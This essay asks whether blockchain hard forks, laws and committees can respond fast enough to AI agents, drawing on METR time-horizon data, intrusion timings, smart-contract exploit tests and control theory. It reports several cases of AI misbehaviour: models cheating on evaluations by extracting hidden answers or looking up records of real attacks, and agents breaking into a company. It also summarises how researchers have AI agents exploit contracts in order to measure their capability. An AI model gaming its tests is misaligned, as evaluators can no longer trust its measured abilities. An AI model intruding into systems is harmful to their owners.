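# Can Hard Forks, Laws and Committees Keep Pace with Autonomous AI?

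## The question and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account, without a person approving each step. Agents can act in seconds, and their abilities have grown quickly. The blockchain communities, legislatures and expert committees that may have to restrain them take weeks to years to change a rule. Whether these groups can keep pace depends on which part of their response is slow, and on what "keeping pace" means.

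On Ethereum, one of the two largest public blockchains, money can move much faster than the rules that govern it can change. The network adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds, according to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*. Anyone may send a transaction, so an agent that holds the keys to an account can move money in well under a minute. Developers began testing the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, on a practice network on October 6, 2026, and planned a second test for October 26. Investing News Network's *Glamsterdam's Impact on Ethereum* (2026) reports that on October 22 they postponed the second test to study whether a change in fees would break applications already running on the network. In late November they rescheduled it for December 15 but set no date for the real network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs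 schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). The test was delayed by 50 days, enough time for the network to add about 360,000 blocks.

### Who can change a blockchain's rules

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep at once. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a chain of blocks, each of which holds a batch of digitally signed transactions and a cryptographic link to the block before it. Altering an old block breaks the links that follow, which reveals the tampering. The computers on the network are called nodes. A full node stores the entire chain and checks each transaction against the rules. Anyone can run one on an open network such as Bitcoin or Ethereum.

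Some participants also add new blocks. On Bitcoin these are miners, who compete to solve computational puzzles. Ethereum used miners too until September 2022, when it switched to validators, who lock up some of the network's currency, ether, as a stake and then propose and confirm blocks.

The rules are part of the software on all these machines, so no single party can change them. According to *Introduction to Ethereum governance*, a guide on the network's community-run website, developers can decline to write a change, node operators can decline to install it, and users and application teams can stop transacting on the chain. Yeung and Galindo Chacon (2019), in *Why do public blockchains need formal and effective internal governance mechanisms?*, point out that neither the technology nor the law obliges a node to upgrade. They also doubt that power on these networks is evenly spread. Only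 a handful of core developers have held the passwords needed to alter Bitcoin's main code, and the large pools in which miners combine their computing power have a lot of power too. A few people therefore have a lot of influence, but nobody can order a rule change, so anyone who wants one has to persuade others to adopt it.

Engineers call a change to the rules a fork. A soft fork tightens the rules so that nodes running the old software still accept the new blocks. Yaga and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a network cuts its maximum block size from 1 megabyte to 0.5. An old node still accepts the smaller blocks. It has a problem only if it produces a block above the new limit, because upgraded nodes will reject that block.

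A hard fork is a rule change that nodes running the old software reject. Raising Bitcoin's block size limit would require one, and the founders of Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin to do this. Everyone has to switch at an agreed block, and those who don't end up on a separate network with its own version of the currency. This happened in 2016, when a minority of Ethereum's users refused a fork that reversed a large theft. Ethereum's planned upgrades, including Glamsterdam, are hard forks.

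Some of the slowness is deliberate. *Introduction to Ethereum governance* acknowledges that the process often gives up speed for openness, and that groups have needed several months, and sometimes years, to work out a proposal. It also says that the researchers who built the Beacon Chain, the separate chain on which Ethereum developed its validator system, set the formal process aside and agreed on changes faster. The community's speed evidently depends on how many people it waits for.

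### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Lawyers were worrying about this mismatch long before AI agents existed. They call it the pacing problem, which arises when a technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. The standard work is a collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), argues that technology is speeding up while law is, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock and regulations becoming harder to change. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others escape meaningful oversight.

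In one of Marchant's cases, the US Congress tied a set of clean-air obligations to the ozone standard of the day and made no allowance for a change in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise it periodically. Lawmakers could have anticipated this problem without foreseeing any new invention. The remedies Marchant suggests for such cases include laws that expire unless lawmakers renew them, compulsory periodic reviews, faster rule-making, and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions.

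The term has since been used in discussions of AI. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calls the pacing problem probably the greatest challenge for practical governance. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complains in the same report that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to write. Participants also applied the phrase to AI safety research falling behind research on making AI more capable.

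In his introduction to the collection edited by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland rejects the proposal that law need not keep up with a technology and can ignore it until its effects are large, leaving disputes to ordinary contract and liability law in the meantime. His first reason is that officials learn a technology more easily if they follow it from the start than if they come to it shortly before launch. His second is that technologies become locked in. Once other systems and businesses depend on a design, it is hard to change, even when everyone can see that a better one was available.

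Lock-in is half of an older argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a line reproduced in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Regulators therefore have the power to steer a technology before they know where to steer it, and have lost most of that power by the time they know.

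Writers on AI often treat the two ideas as one. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), for example, cites Collingridge and Marchant together as sources for a single pacing problem. The ideas overlap but call for different solutions. The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology, so a faster legislature would reduce it. Faster lawmaking would not resolve the Collingridge dilemma, because a technology is easiest to control in its early years, when lawmakers don't yet know what to forbid.

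In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety risks, Parson argues that history refutes the extreme version of the dilemma. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, but they caught up because, although the cars were new in some respects, the harm involved known pollutants, known chemistry and known kinds of regulation. In nuclear power and civil aviation, the risks were harder to learn about, since serious accidents are rare and have complex causes. But control was easier because a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

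Parson qualifies the optimistic reading by counting late control as success only if the damage doesn't lead to sudden collapse or become irreversible in the meantime. He also names types of risk that have turned out worse, including those from diffuse, expansive and loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI agents look more like those capabilities than like car exhaust, though parts of the problem, such as theft, fraud and computer intrusion, are familiar.

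As Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge looked for ways to decide under ignorance and still be able to recover, rather than concluding that control was hopeless. He favoured keeping several technical options open so that no single one becomes indispensable, choosing many small units over a few huge ones, and making decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. On this view, an institution's foresight matters less than how soon it can find and undo an error, which depends on the steps between the first sign of trouble and the remedy.

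### The response loop

Any institutional response passes through a response loop of five stages. Somebody has to detect that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, carry out the decision, and check whether it worked. If it didn't, the loop starts again. David Rejeski, in the collection edited by Marchant and colleagues, describes a similar sequence of identification, analysis, recommendation and implementation, and calls it "interminably long". He prefers early-warning systems and a habit of learning from mistakes, which would strengthen the first and last stages of the loop.

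The trouble with Glamsterdam's fees illustrates these stages, though here the possible harm came from the planned rule change itself. ChainSecurity, a security firm, detected the problem and warned that the new fees could affect existing contracts, the programs that run on the blockchain. The next stage was understanding the problem. One developer estimated that some 15,000 contracts could be affected, and auditors and researchers found about 200 potential trouble spots. On November 26 the developers decided to keep the fee change without major alterations. The teams behind affected contracts must carry out part of that decision, and they have until December 15 to deal with critical issues and until January 10 for the rest. Everyone can check the result on the test network before the upgrade reaches real money, which CryptoPotato expects in late January or early February.

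Five weeks passed between the postponement and the decision, and carrying it out will take about two months more. A slow process can be necessary to avoid breaking things. If the developers had kept to the October schedule, the owners of vulnerable contracts would have had less time to repair them.

The response delay is the time from the start of a harmful event or change until a response takes effect, and it is the measure that matters for harm. An institution that votes within a day but needs a month to notice the problem has a response delay of more than a month, so faster voting would hardly help. A response can take effect before every stage is complete. For example, a bank freezes a stolen card before it knows who took it, because stopping the loss requires much less understanding than finding the thief or redesigning the card.

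### Two kinds of speed, three ways to keep pace

"AI is fast" can refer to speed of action, which is how quickly a running system takes its next step and how many steps it can take before a person looks. It can also refer to how quickly capability compounds as each generation of systems outdoes the one before. This is usually measured by doubling time, the period in which some measured ability doubles. A system can be fast in one sense without being fast in the other. A thermostat reacts within seconds but never improves, while a research system might spend days on each task and still be twice as capable next year.

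They also strain different parts of an institution. Quick action leaves less time between the first sign of trouble and the finished damage, so it puts the most pressure on detection and on whoever can stop the system. Compounding capability makes rules go out of date sooner. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* is mainly about this second problem. Regulation that takes years, such as the EU's AI Act, has to govern systems that change in months, and the pace may increase further because AI companies now use their own models to debug code and design experiments. This mismatch would remain even if AI systems acted no faster than people.

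Ethereum's developers are already debating such a case. A large quantum computer would break the digital signatures on which most blockchains rely, and Yaga and colleagues note that a hard fork may be the only remedy when a network's cryptography fails. Ethereum's target for being ready is 2029. In November 2026 Ethlabs, a research group, proposed 2027 instead, arguing that AI is bringing the danger closer. Its co-founder Caspar Schwarz-Schilling wanted to free up time by dropping a prominent feature from the upgrade after Glamsterdam. The Block reports that the developers reached no decision at their meeting and postponed the question for about two weeks. Although no agent has attacked anything in this case, the worry is that the present rules will become obsolete sooner than the community had planned.

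"Keeping pace" is just as ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about slow institutions comes from people holding them to different tests. The most demanding test is prevention, which requires a safeguard to be in force before the harm begins. Containment requires only that the response take effect while there is still harm left to stop. Updating requires a new rule to arrive before changes in the technology make it obsolete. This can take years if the technology is stable. Containment may have to happen within minutes, but it rarely needs a new rule, only someone able to act.

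In March 2013 Bitcoin's blockchain accidentally split in two. As Yeung and Galindo Chacon recount, the core developers asked the biggest mining pools to return to the old chain and give up the coins they had earned with the upgraded software. The pools agreed, and Bitcoin continued as a single ledger. The community had failed to prevent the split but contained it without a vote or any formal authority, probably because the developers had only a few large pools to persuade.

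## How fast AI systems act and improve

Some of the best measurements of how quickly containment has to happen come from security companies, which time what intruders do once inside a computer network. CrowdStrike and Mandiant publish two widely quoted sets of figures. Both companies sell protection against such attacks and see only the cases that reach them, so their figures are more reliable for rough timescales than for exact times.

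CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move to other machines on a network after first gaining access. Criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025. CrowdStrike calls this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds, and in one case data began to leave the network within four minutes of first access.

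Mandiant, which belongs to Google Cloud, measures a different step, the hand-off between criminal groups. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which might deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median time to this hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. The figure covers only the transfer between the two groups, not the time an attack takes to spread. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. The hand-off also became faster for a mundane reason. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the two no longer need to arrange a sale.

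It is unclear how much of this speed comes from AI. CrowdStrike attributes much of it to AI and reports an 89% increase in activity by attackers who use AI. Its examples include a Russian group that automated reconnaissance with a language model and a criminal group that used AI-written scripts to steal passwords faster. But its announcement does not include a separate breakout time for attacks that involved AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still begin with human and organisational failures. Both companies' figures predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

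People and ordinary scripts can already act faster than a committee, even without AI. They often act before anyone detects them, too. The median dwell time reported by Mandiant, the period an intruder spends on a network before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. Kutscher advises treating even routine malware alerts as signs that a second, more serious intrusion is about to begin, and acting before it does.

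### How METR measures improvement

Improvement in AI capability is harder to time than an intrusion because researchers keep having to change the tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master a test, and nobody can compare their scores on it with scores on the harder test that replaces it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, addressed this by using the time a task takes a person as a common scale. Its researchers combined three collections of tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from one-second jobs to problems that take an expert eight hours.

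METR has models attempt tasks and relates each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on METR-style tasks that take a skilled person five hours. It doesn't necessarily run for five hours itself, and it can't do everything a person could do in an afternoon.

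A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Its horizon at 80% was about the same as that of older models.

METR's best-known result is the doubling time of this horizon, which depends on the years included. METR first estimated about seven months, using six years of models. In January 2026 it revised the suite, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and calculated 89 days for the period since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives about four months. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, a four-month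 one by 8, and an 89-day one by about 17. The seven-month figure includes the slower years before 2024, so it probably understates the recent pace.

METR's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the best models. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. For a strong model, these are long tasks, and someone has to time a skilled person doing them. METR already had few such tasks for Opus 4.5. The upper end of that model's estimated range was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

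*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published on November 20. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

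Training plausibly explains the difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer. The steep trend therefore applies most directly to work such as coding, mathematics and some kinds of hacking. It is a poor guide to how well a model would set a research agenda or draft a statute.

### Is the pace itself increasing?

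*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares how well straight and curved trend lines predict data not used to fit them, on four measures of AI capability. Three of the four give strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That could have been a single jump, but the acceleration could continue if AI also speeds up AI research.

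To investigate this possibility, METR staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 people. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusions at length. METR thinks Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is a company index combining many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

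Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's version of the index have corresponded to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. If the rule holds, doubling the index's growth rate would roughly halve the horizon's doubling time.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Researchers were using it mainly as an assistant. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

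Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of the reasons METR gives for caution about its own estimate: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable calculations give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure is probably more relevant to a legislature, since it writes rules for the whole industry and Anthropic may partly have been catching up.

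Outsiders can't settle how much AI R&D has accelerated at Anthropic because most of the best evidence is secret. A notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but a twofold speedup is too uncertain to write into a law.

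### Two tests on smart contracts

Smart contracts hold funds and their code is generally public, so researchers can measure how well AI agents exploit them by staging thefts on a private copy of the blockchain and counting the proceeds. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, using 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, an AI agent had up to an hour on a simulated chain to find a flaw and finish with more money than it started with. Ten models, with eight attempts at each contract, together exploited 207 contracts for $550.1 million in simulated proceeds.

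The models' training data might have included accounts of some of those thefts, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts that attackers exploited after the training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, about 56%, for up to $4.6 million in simulated proceeds. A year earlier, agents had exploited 2%, for about $5,000. Over that year the proceeds doubled roughly every 1.3 months.

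Two contracts supplied 92% of the $4.6 million. On one of them, Opus 4.5 collected $3.5 million and GPT-5 only $1.12 million, because Opus 4.5 applied the same flaw more widely. The researchers found no meaningful link between an exploit's complexity and its proceeds, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held. The dollar trend therefore reflects the contracts' balances as well as the agents' skill. Without the top two contracts, about $370,000 remains, which is still some 70 times the starting figure and would mean a doubling about every two months. Growth was fast either way, but a doubling time of 1.3 months is too precise, and the researchers expect the trend to level off eventually.

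The researchers also tested two agents on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new vulnerabilities, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218. The researchers had no way to contact the developer of one of the two contracts, so nobody who could repair it knew about the flaw. Four days later, a real attacker found the same flaw and took about $1,000.

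A 2026 test by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a less alarming result. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes the test, which used 20 past thefts on Ethereum. DeFi, or decentralised finance, means trading and lending services run by smart contracts. All the thefts involved manipulated prices, a kind of attack that takes several coordinated steps. The testers gave OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT 5.4, standard software tools and counted any profit above $100 as a success.

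The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases, but the testers then discovered that it had been looking up the records of the real attacks. When they cut off access to later information, it succeeded in 2. They then gave it structured guidance, and it succeeded in 14, or 70%. Because they had written that guidance from the same 20 incidents to find the agent's upper limit, the 70% does not predict how often it would succeed against an unfamiliar contract.

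Even when the agent failed, it correctly identified the weakness. It made mistakes in combining the steps or estimating the profit, and it sometimes abandoned a workable plan because it thought the plan wouldn't pay. When the testers lowered the profit threshold from $10,000 to $100, the agent persisted longer and succeeded more often.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because a16z crypto chose a harder class of theft, while Xiao and colleagues included many kinds and allowed eight attempts. In both, an agent's success seems to depend on what it has access to as well as on the model. This makes capability harder to track, since an attacker with good notes can do much better without a new model.

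### Where change is slower

The best evidence against a general explosion in ability comes from the AI companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports how often coding agents succeed at research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, estimated success did rise, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But the results vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

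Naam applies a stricter standard, 80% success, to the same data and gets much shorter horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the prominent forecast *AI 2027* would predict.

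Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times too long. Naam is probably right that performance on messy work lags behind performance on tidy tests. But four months is a short period for projecting a growth rate, and the near doubling of success on two-to-four-hour tasks points the other way.

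Outside the AI companies, adoption adds another delay. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, argues that American companies won't hand work over to frontier models just because the models have set a new autonomy record. At OpenAI, by contrast, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

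### Which speed matters to which institution

Slow adoption gives some institutions more time than others. A company that delegates its accounts to an agent needs it to be right almost every time, so an 80% success rate may be too low. A thief can profit even when most attempts fail. GPT-5 found a profitable flaw in two of 2,849 contracts and still covered its costs, because each attempt cost $1.22 on average. Lawmakers concerned with jobs or consumer protection can therefore watch how quickly businesses adopt agents, while those concerned with theft and computer intrusion should look at the cost of an attempt and the value of a rare success.

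For anyone trying to contain an attack in progress, the relevant rate is how fast the attacker acts. Knowing whether capability doubles in four months or seven doesn't help a network operator facing a 29-minute breakout or a team trying to freeze stolen funds on a blockchain.

Communities take months to plan and carry out a hard fork, so improvement in AI systems matters more to them. A contract that is safe from AI agents when developers begin an upgrade may be vulnerable to newer agents by the time the upgrade goes live. Exploits are also getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues calculate that an attacker could obtain about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same computing budget as six months earlier.

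Improvement in AI systems matters most to legislatures and standards committees because they take the longest to write and revise rules. The measurements they depend on can also go out of date before their rules do. METR rebuilt its task suite in January 2026 and had to extend it again by November. A committee that needs years to write a standard would do better to specify how evaluators should update their tests than to set a particular score.

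## What delay costs: the arithmetic

Suppose a community takes L months to respond to a problem that doubles every T months. The problem doubles L/T times before the response takes effect, so it grows to 2^(L/T) times its original size. If it doubles every four months, it will be twice as large after a four-month delay and four times as large after an eight-month delay.

The formula shows how much harm from AI agents would grow during a delay if that harm doubled every four months. Four months is one estimate of how fast the time horizon of AI systems has been doubling, and nobody has shown that harm doubles at the same rate.

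| Response delay (L) | Doubling time (T) | Size at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 months | 1.1 times |
| 33 days | 4 months | 1.2 times |
| 13.5 months | 4 months | 10 times |
| 13.5 months | 7 months | 3.8 times |
| 24 months | 4 months | 64 times |

Two of these delays come from Ethereum, which took 33 days to reverse the 2016 theft and needs about 13.5 months for a planned upgrade. Delays much shorter than the doubling time add little to the problem. Waiting 33 days instead of 14 makes it 11% larger, while waiting 24 months instead of 13.5 makes it six times as large.

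The assumed doubling time also matters more as the delay gets longer. For the planned upgrade, growth is 3.8 times with METR's older estimate of seven months and about 25 times with its 89-day estimate. For the 33-day response, it is 1.1 and 1.3 times. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Over three years, growth is 35 times with a seven-month doubling time and 512 times with a four-month one. That range is too wide for lawmakers to use the formula as a forecast, but either figure implies that AI systems would be very different by the time a law written for today's took effect.

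The formula worked well for Covid-19. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020) estimated that European cases at first doubled about every three days, and that the effect of a new restriction typically appeared in the figures nine days later. Cases should therefore double three times, an eightfold rise, before the effect appears. After the UK government advised people with symptoms to isolate on March 13, 2020, daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold over the next nine days before growth began to slow.

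Pellis and colleagues also note that doubling a hospital's capacity would have gained only three days. In general, an institution that doubles the harm it can absorb gains one doubling time, however much the extra capacity cost. It does better to act while the problem is small. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, calculates that active cases peaked at 8 times their level at the time of decision in Italy and 10 times in France. To avoid being overwhelmed, a health system in Italy's position therefore had to act when it was using only an eighth of its capacity.

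### Steady harm and irreversible harm

Some harm accumulates at a constant rate, so halving the delay halves the loss. If a faulty billing agent overcharges a company's customers by $1,000 a day, they will have lost $14,000 after 14 days and $33,000 after 33.

If the daily loss also doubles every T months, the total is the starting rate times (T/ln 2) × (2^(L/T) − 1), where ln 2 is about 0.69. A four-month doubling time adds only about 4% to the total over 14 days, but over 24 months it raises the total from about $730,000 to $11 million.

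Other harm becomes irreversible at a particular moment, H, for example when an intruder publishes stolen files or a thief moves money beyond anyone's reach. A response can prevent this harm only if L is less than H. Even a large improvement in speed is worthless if the response still comes after H. If the files will be public in an hour, cutting the response time from 30 days to 3 won't protect them.

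H is rarely known in advance, and it varies. The criminal intruders in CrowdStrike's figures took 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine, but the fastest took 27 seconds. A team that can isolate a machine within 20 minutes would stop the average intruder from spreading, but not the fastest. How often the team acts in time is a more useful measure than its average response time. The team can also improve its chances without working faster, by delaying H. A bank that holds large transfers for a day, for example, gives its investigators a day to examine them.

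### Shortening the longest stage

Saving a day has the same value at every stage of the response loop before the remedy takes effect, but the longest stage usually has the most days to save.

In a hypothetical case, a community spends half a month detecting a problem, one month understanding it, two months deciding what to do and ten months carrying out the decision. If the problem doubles every four months, it grows about 10 times over those 13.5 months. Deciding instantly would reduce that to 7.3 times, while halving the time to carry out the decision instead would reduce it to about 4.4 times. Reformers may be tempted to start with political argument because it is the most visible part of the process, even when most of the delay lies elsewhere.

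For Covid-19, Casella allows two to four days for governments to decide on a measure and put it into practice. The delay in measuring the epidemic was longer, at 9 to 12 days, because most people took a test only once they had serious symptoms and then waited for the result. Laboratories could in principle return results within hours but often took a week or more, so speeding them up could have saved more time than speeding up government decisions.

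Detection often takes longest for network intrusions, too. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. A security team that cut its reaction time from two hours to one would barely reduce the total time intruders had.

### Correcting a problem with old information

A single response is the simplest case. Many institutions adjust their rules repeatedly, tightening them when the latest figures look bad and relaxing them when the figures improve. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such feedback, has a standard equation for this:

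x'(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

Here x(t) is the gap between the present level of harm and the level the community will tolerate, and x'(t) is its rate of change. The growth rate a is ln 2 divided by the doubling time. The institution pushes back with strength k, in proportion to the gap as it was a time τ ago. That delay includes the age of the institution's figures and the time its measures need to take effect.

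Without a delay, any k larger than a would close the gap. With a delay, k must also stay below an upper limit. At that limit, the gap swings back and forth by a constant amount at some frequency ω. Substituting this swing into the equation gives two conditions, a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/a, or tan y = y/(aτ), where y = ωτ. Since tan y is larger than y for any angle between zero and a right angle, a solution in that range exists only if aτ is less than 1. As aτ approaches 1, the upper limit on k falls towards a, and once aτ reaches 1, no value of k can close the gap.

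*A geometric approach for stability analysis of delay systems* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same threshold by another method, finding a stable region when aτ is below 1 and none when it is above 1. Mirkin's engineering course notes, *Time Delays in Control Systems* (2024), derive a formula for the longest delay that each strength of correction can tolerate. That delay approaches 1/a for the gentlest corrections that still work and gets shorter as the correction gets stronger.

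In terms of the doubling time T, τ must be less than 1.44 T, which is 5.8 months if harm doubles every four months and 10.1 months if it doubles every seven. The institution has less room for misjudgement as its delay approaches this limit. If harm doubles every four months and the delay is one month, k can be anywhere from 1 to 8.4 times the growth rate. With a three-month delay the upper end falls to 2.4, and with a five-month delay it falls to 1.2.

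The reason is that if the institution reacts weakly, the problem outgrows the correction, and if it reacts strongly, it keeps correcting after the gap has closed because the figures still show the old gap. It goes on tightening rules that are already too tight, and when the figures finally show this, it relaxes them for too long as well. When the delay exceeds 1.44 doubling times, any correction strong enough to catch up with the problem also produces swings that get larger.

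Overreaction can do this even when the problem isn't growing. In an unfamiliar shower, for example, people often keep turning the tap because the hot water takes time to arrive. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives π/2, or about 1.57, as the exact limit in this case on the strength of the correction times the delay. A committee that corrects at a rate equal to the whole reported gap per month would therefore need a delay of less than about 1.6 months. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) finds a similar threshold for epidemics, where control becomes unstable if the delay is too long compared with the average time a person stays infectious.

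Real institutions work from a mixture of old and recent reports, so a single fixed τ is a simplification, though it seems to be a harmless one. Zhou and colleagues find the same threshold when they spread the delay around an average using a common family of distributions. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) shows that a loop without growth of its own is stable under a mixture of delays whenever it is stable under a single delay with the same average.

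### The practical limit is much stricter

The 1.44 limit assumes that the institution knows exactly how strong its measures are, which is seldom true. Casella cites estimates from 11 European countries in which a lockdown could have reduced transmission by anywhere from 10% to 80%. He calculates that for control to keep working despite such uncertainty, the whole delay must be less than about a quarter of a doubling time.

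The limit is about 27 days if the doubling time is four months, and about 48 days if it is seven. A community that needs 33 days for each adjustment would be too slow in the first case but fast enough in the second, and researchers still dispute the doubling time. Casella derived the limit for one type of controller and acknowledges that no theorem extends it to every possible policy. It is best read as a warning about how far the practical limit falls below the theoretical one.

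European governments were far outside it. Before lockdown, the measurement delay alone was roughly two doubling times. Casella concludes that they could not have held the epidemic at a chosen level by fine adjustments, but that early measures strong enough to make cases fall could work. Such measures don't need constant correction, so one firm restriction may be safer for a slow institution than a series of carefully calibrated ones, although it also gives up more if the danger turns out to be small.

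Both limits depend on the growth rate multiplied by the delay, so halving either one helps equally. For very fast problems, neither change may be enough to keep people in the loop. If an attack doubled the number of infected machines every ten minutes, the theoretical limit would be about 14 minutes and Casella's about two, which leaves little time for a queue of human reviewers. Stein (2003) observed that most of the dangerous uses of automatic control involve systems that run away too violently for anyone to control by hand. He also warned that automatic control done badly can have dire consequences.

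### Acting on a forecast

An institution can tolerate a longer delay if it responds to the trend as well as the latest reported level. Mirkin shows that a controller that does this can double the theoretical limit to 2/a, or about 11.5 months at a four-month doubling time. Getting close to that limit requires very finely tuned settings.

With a correct forecast, the limit disappears. The institution takes the old figure, works out how much the problem will have grown by the time a new measure takes effect, and subtracts the effect of measures it has already ordered but can't yet see in the figures. It then responds to the result as though there were no delay. Mirkin proves that the corrected system behaves just like one without a delay. The subtraction prevents the overreaction by keeping the institution from ordering the same measures again.

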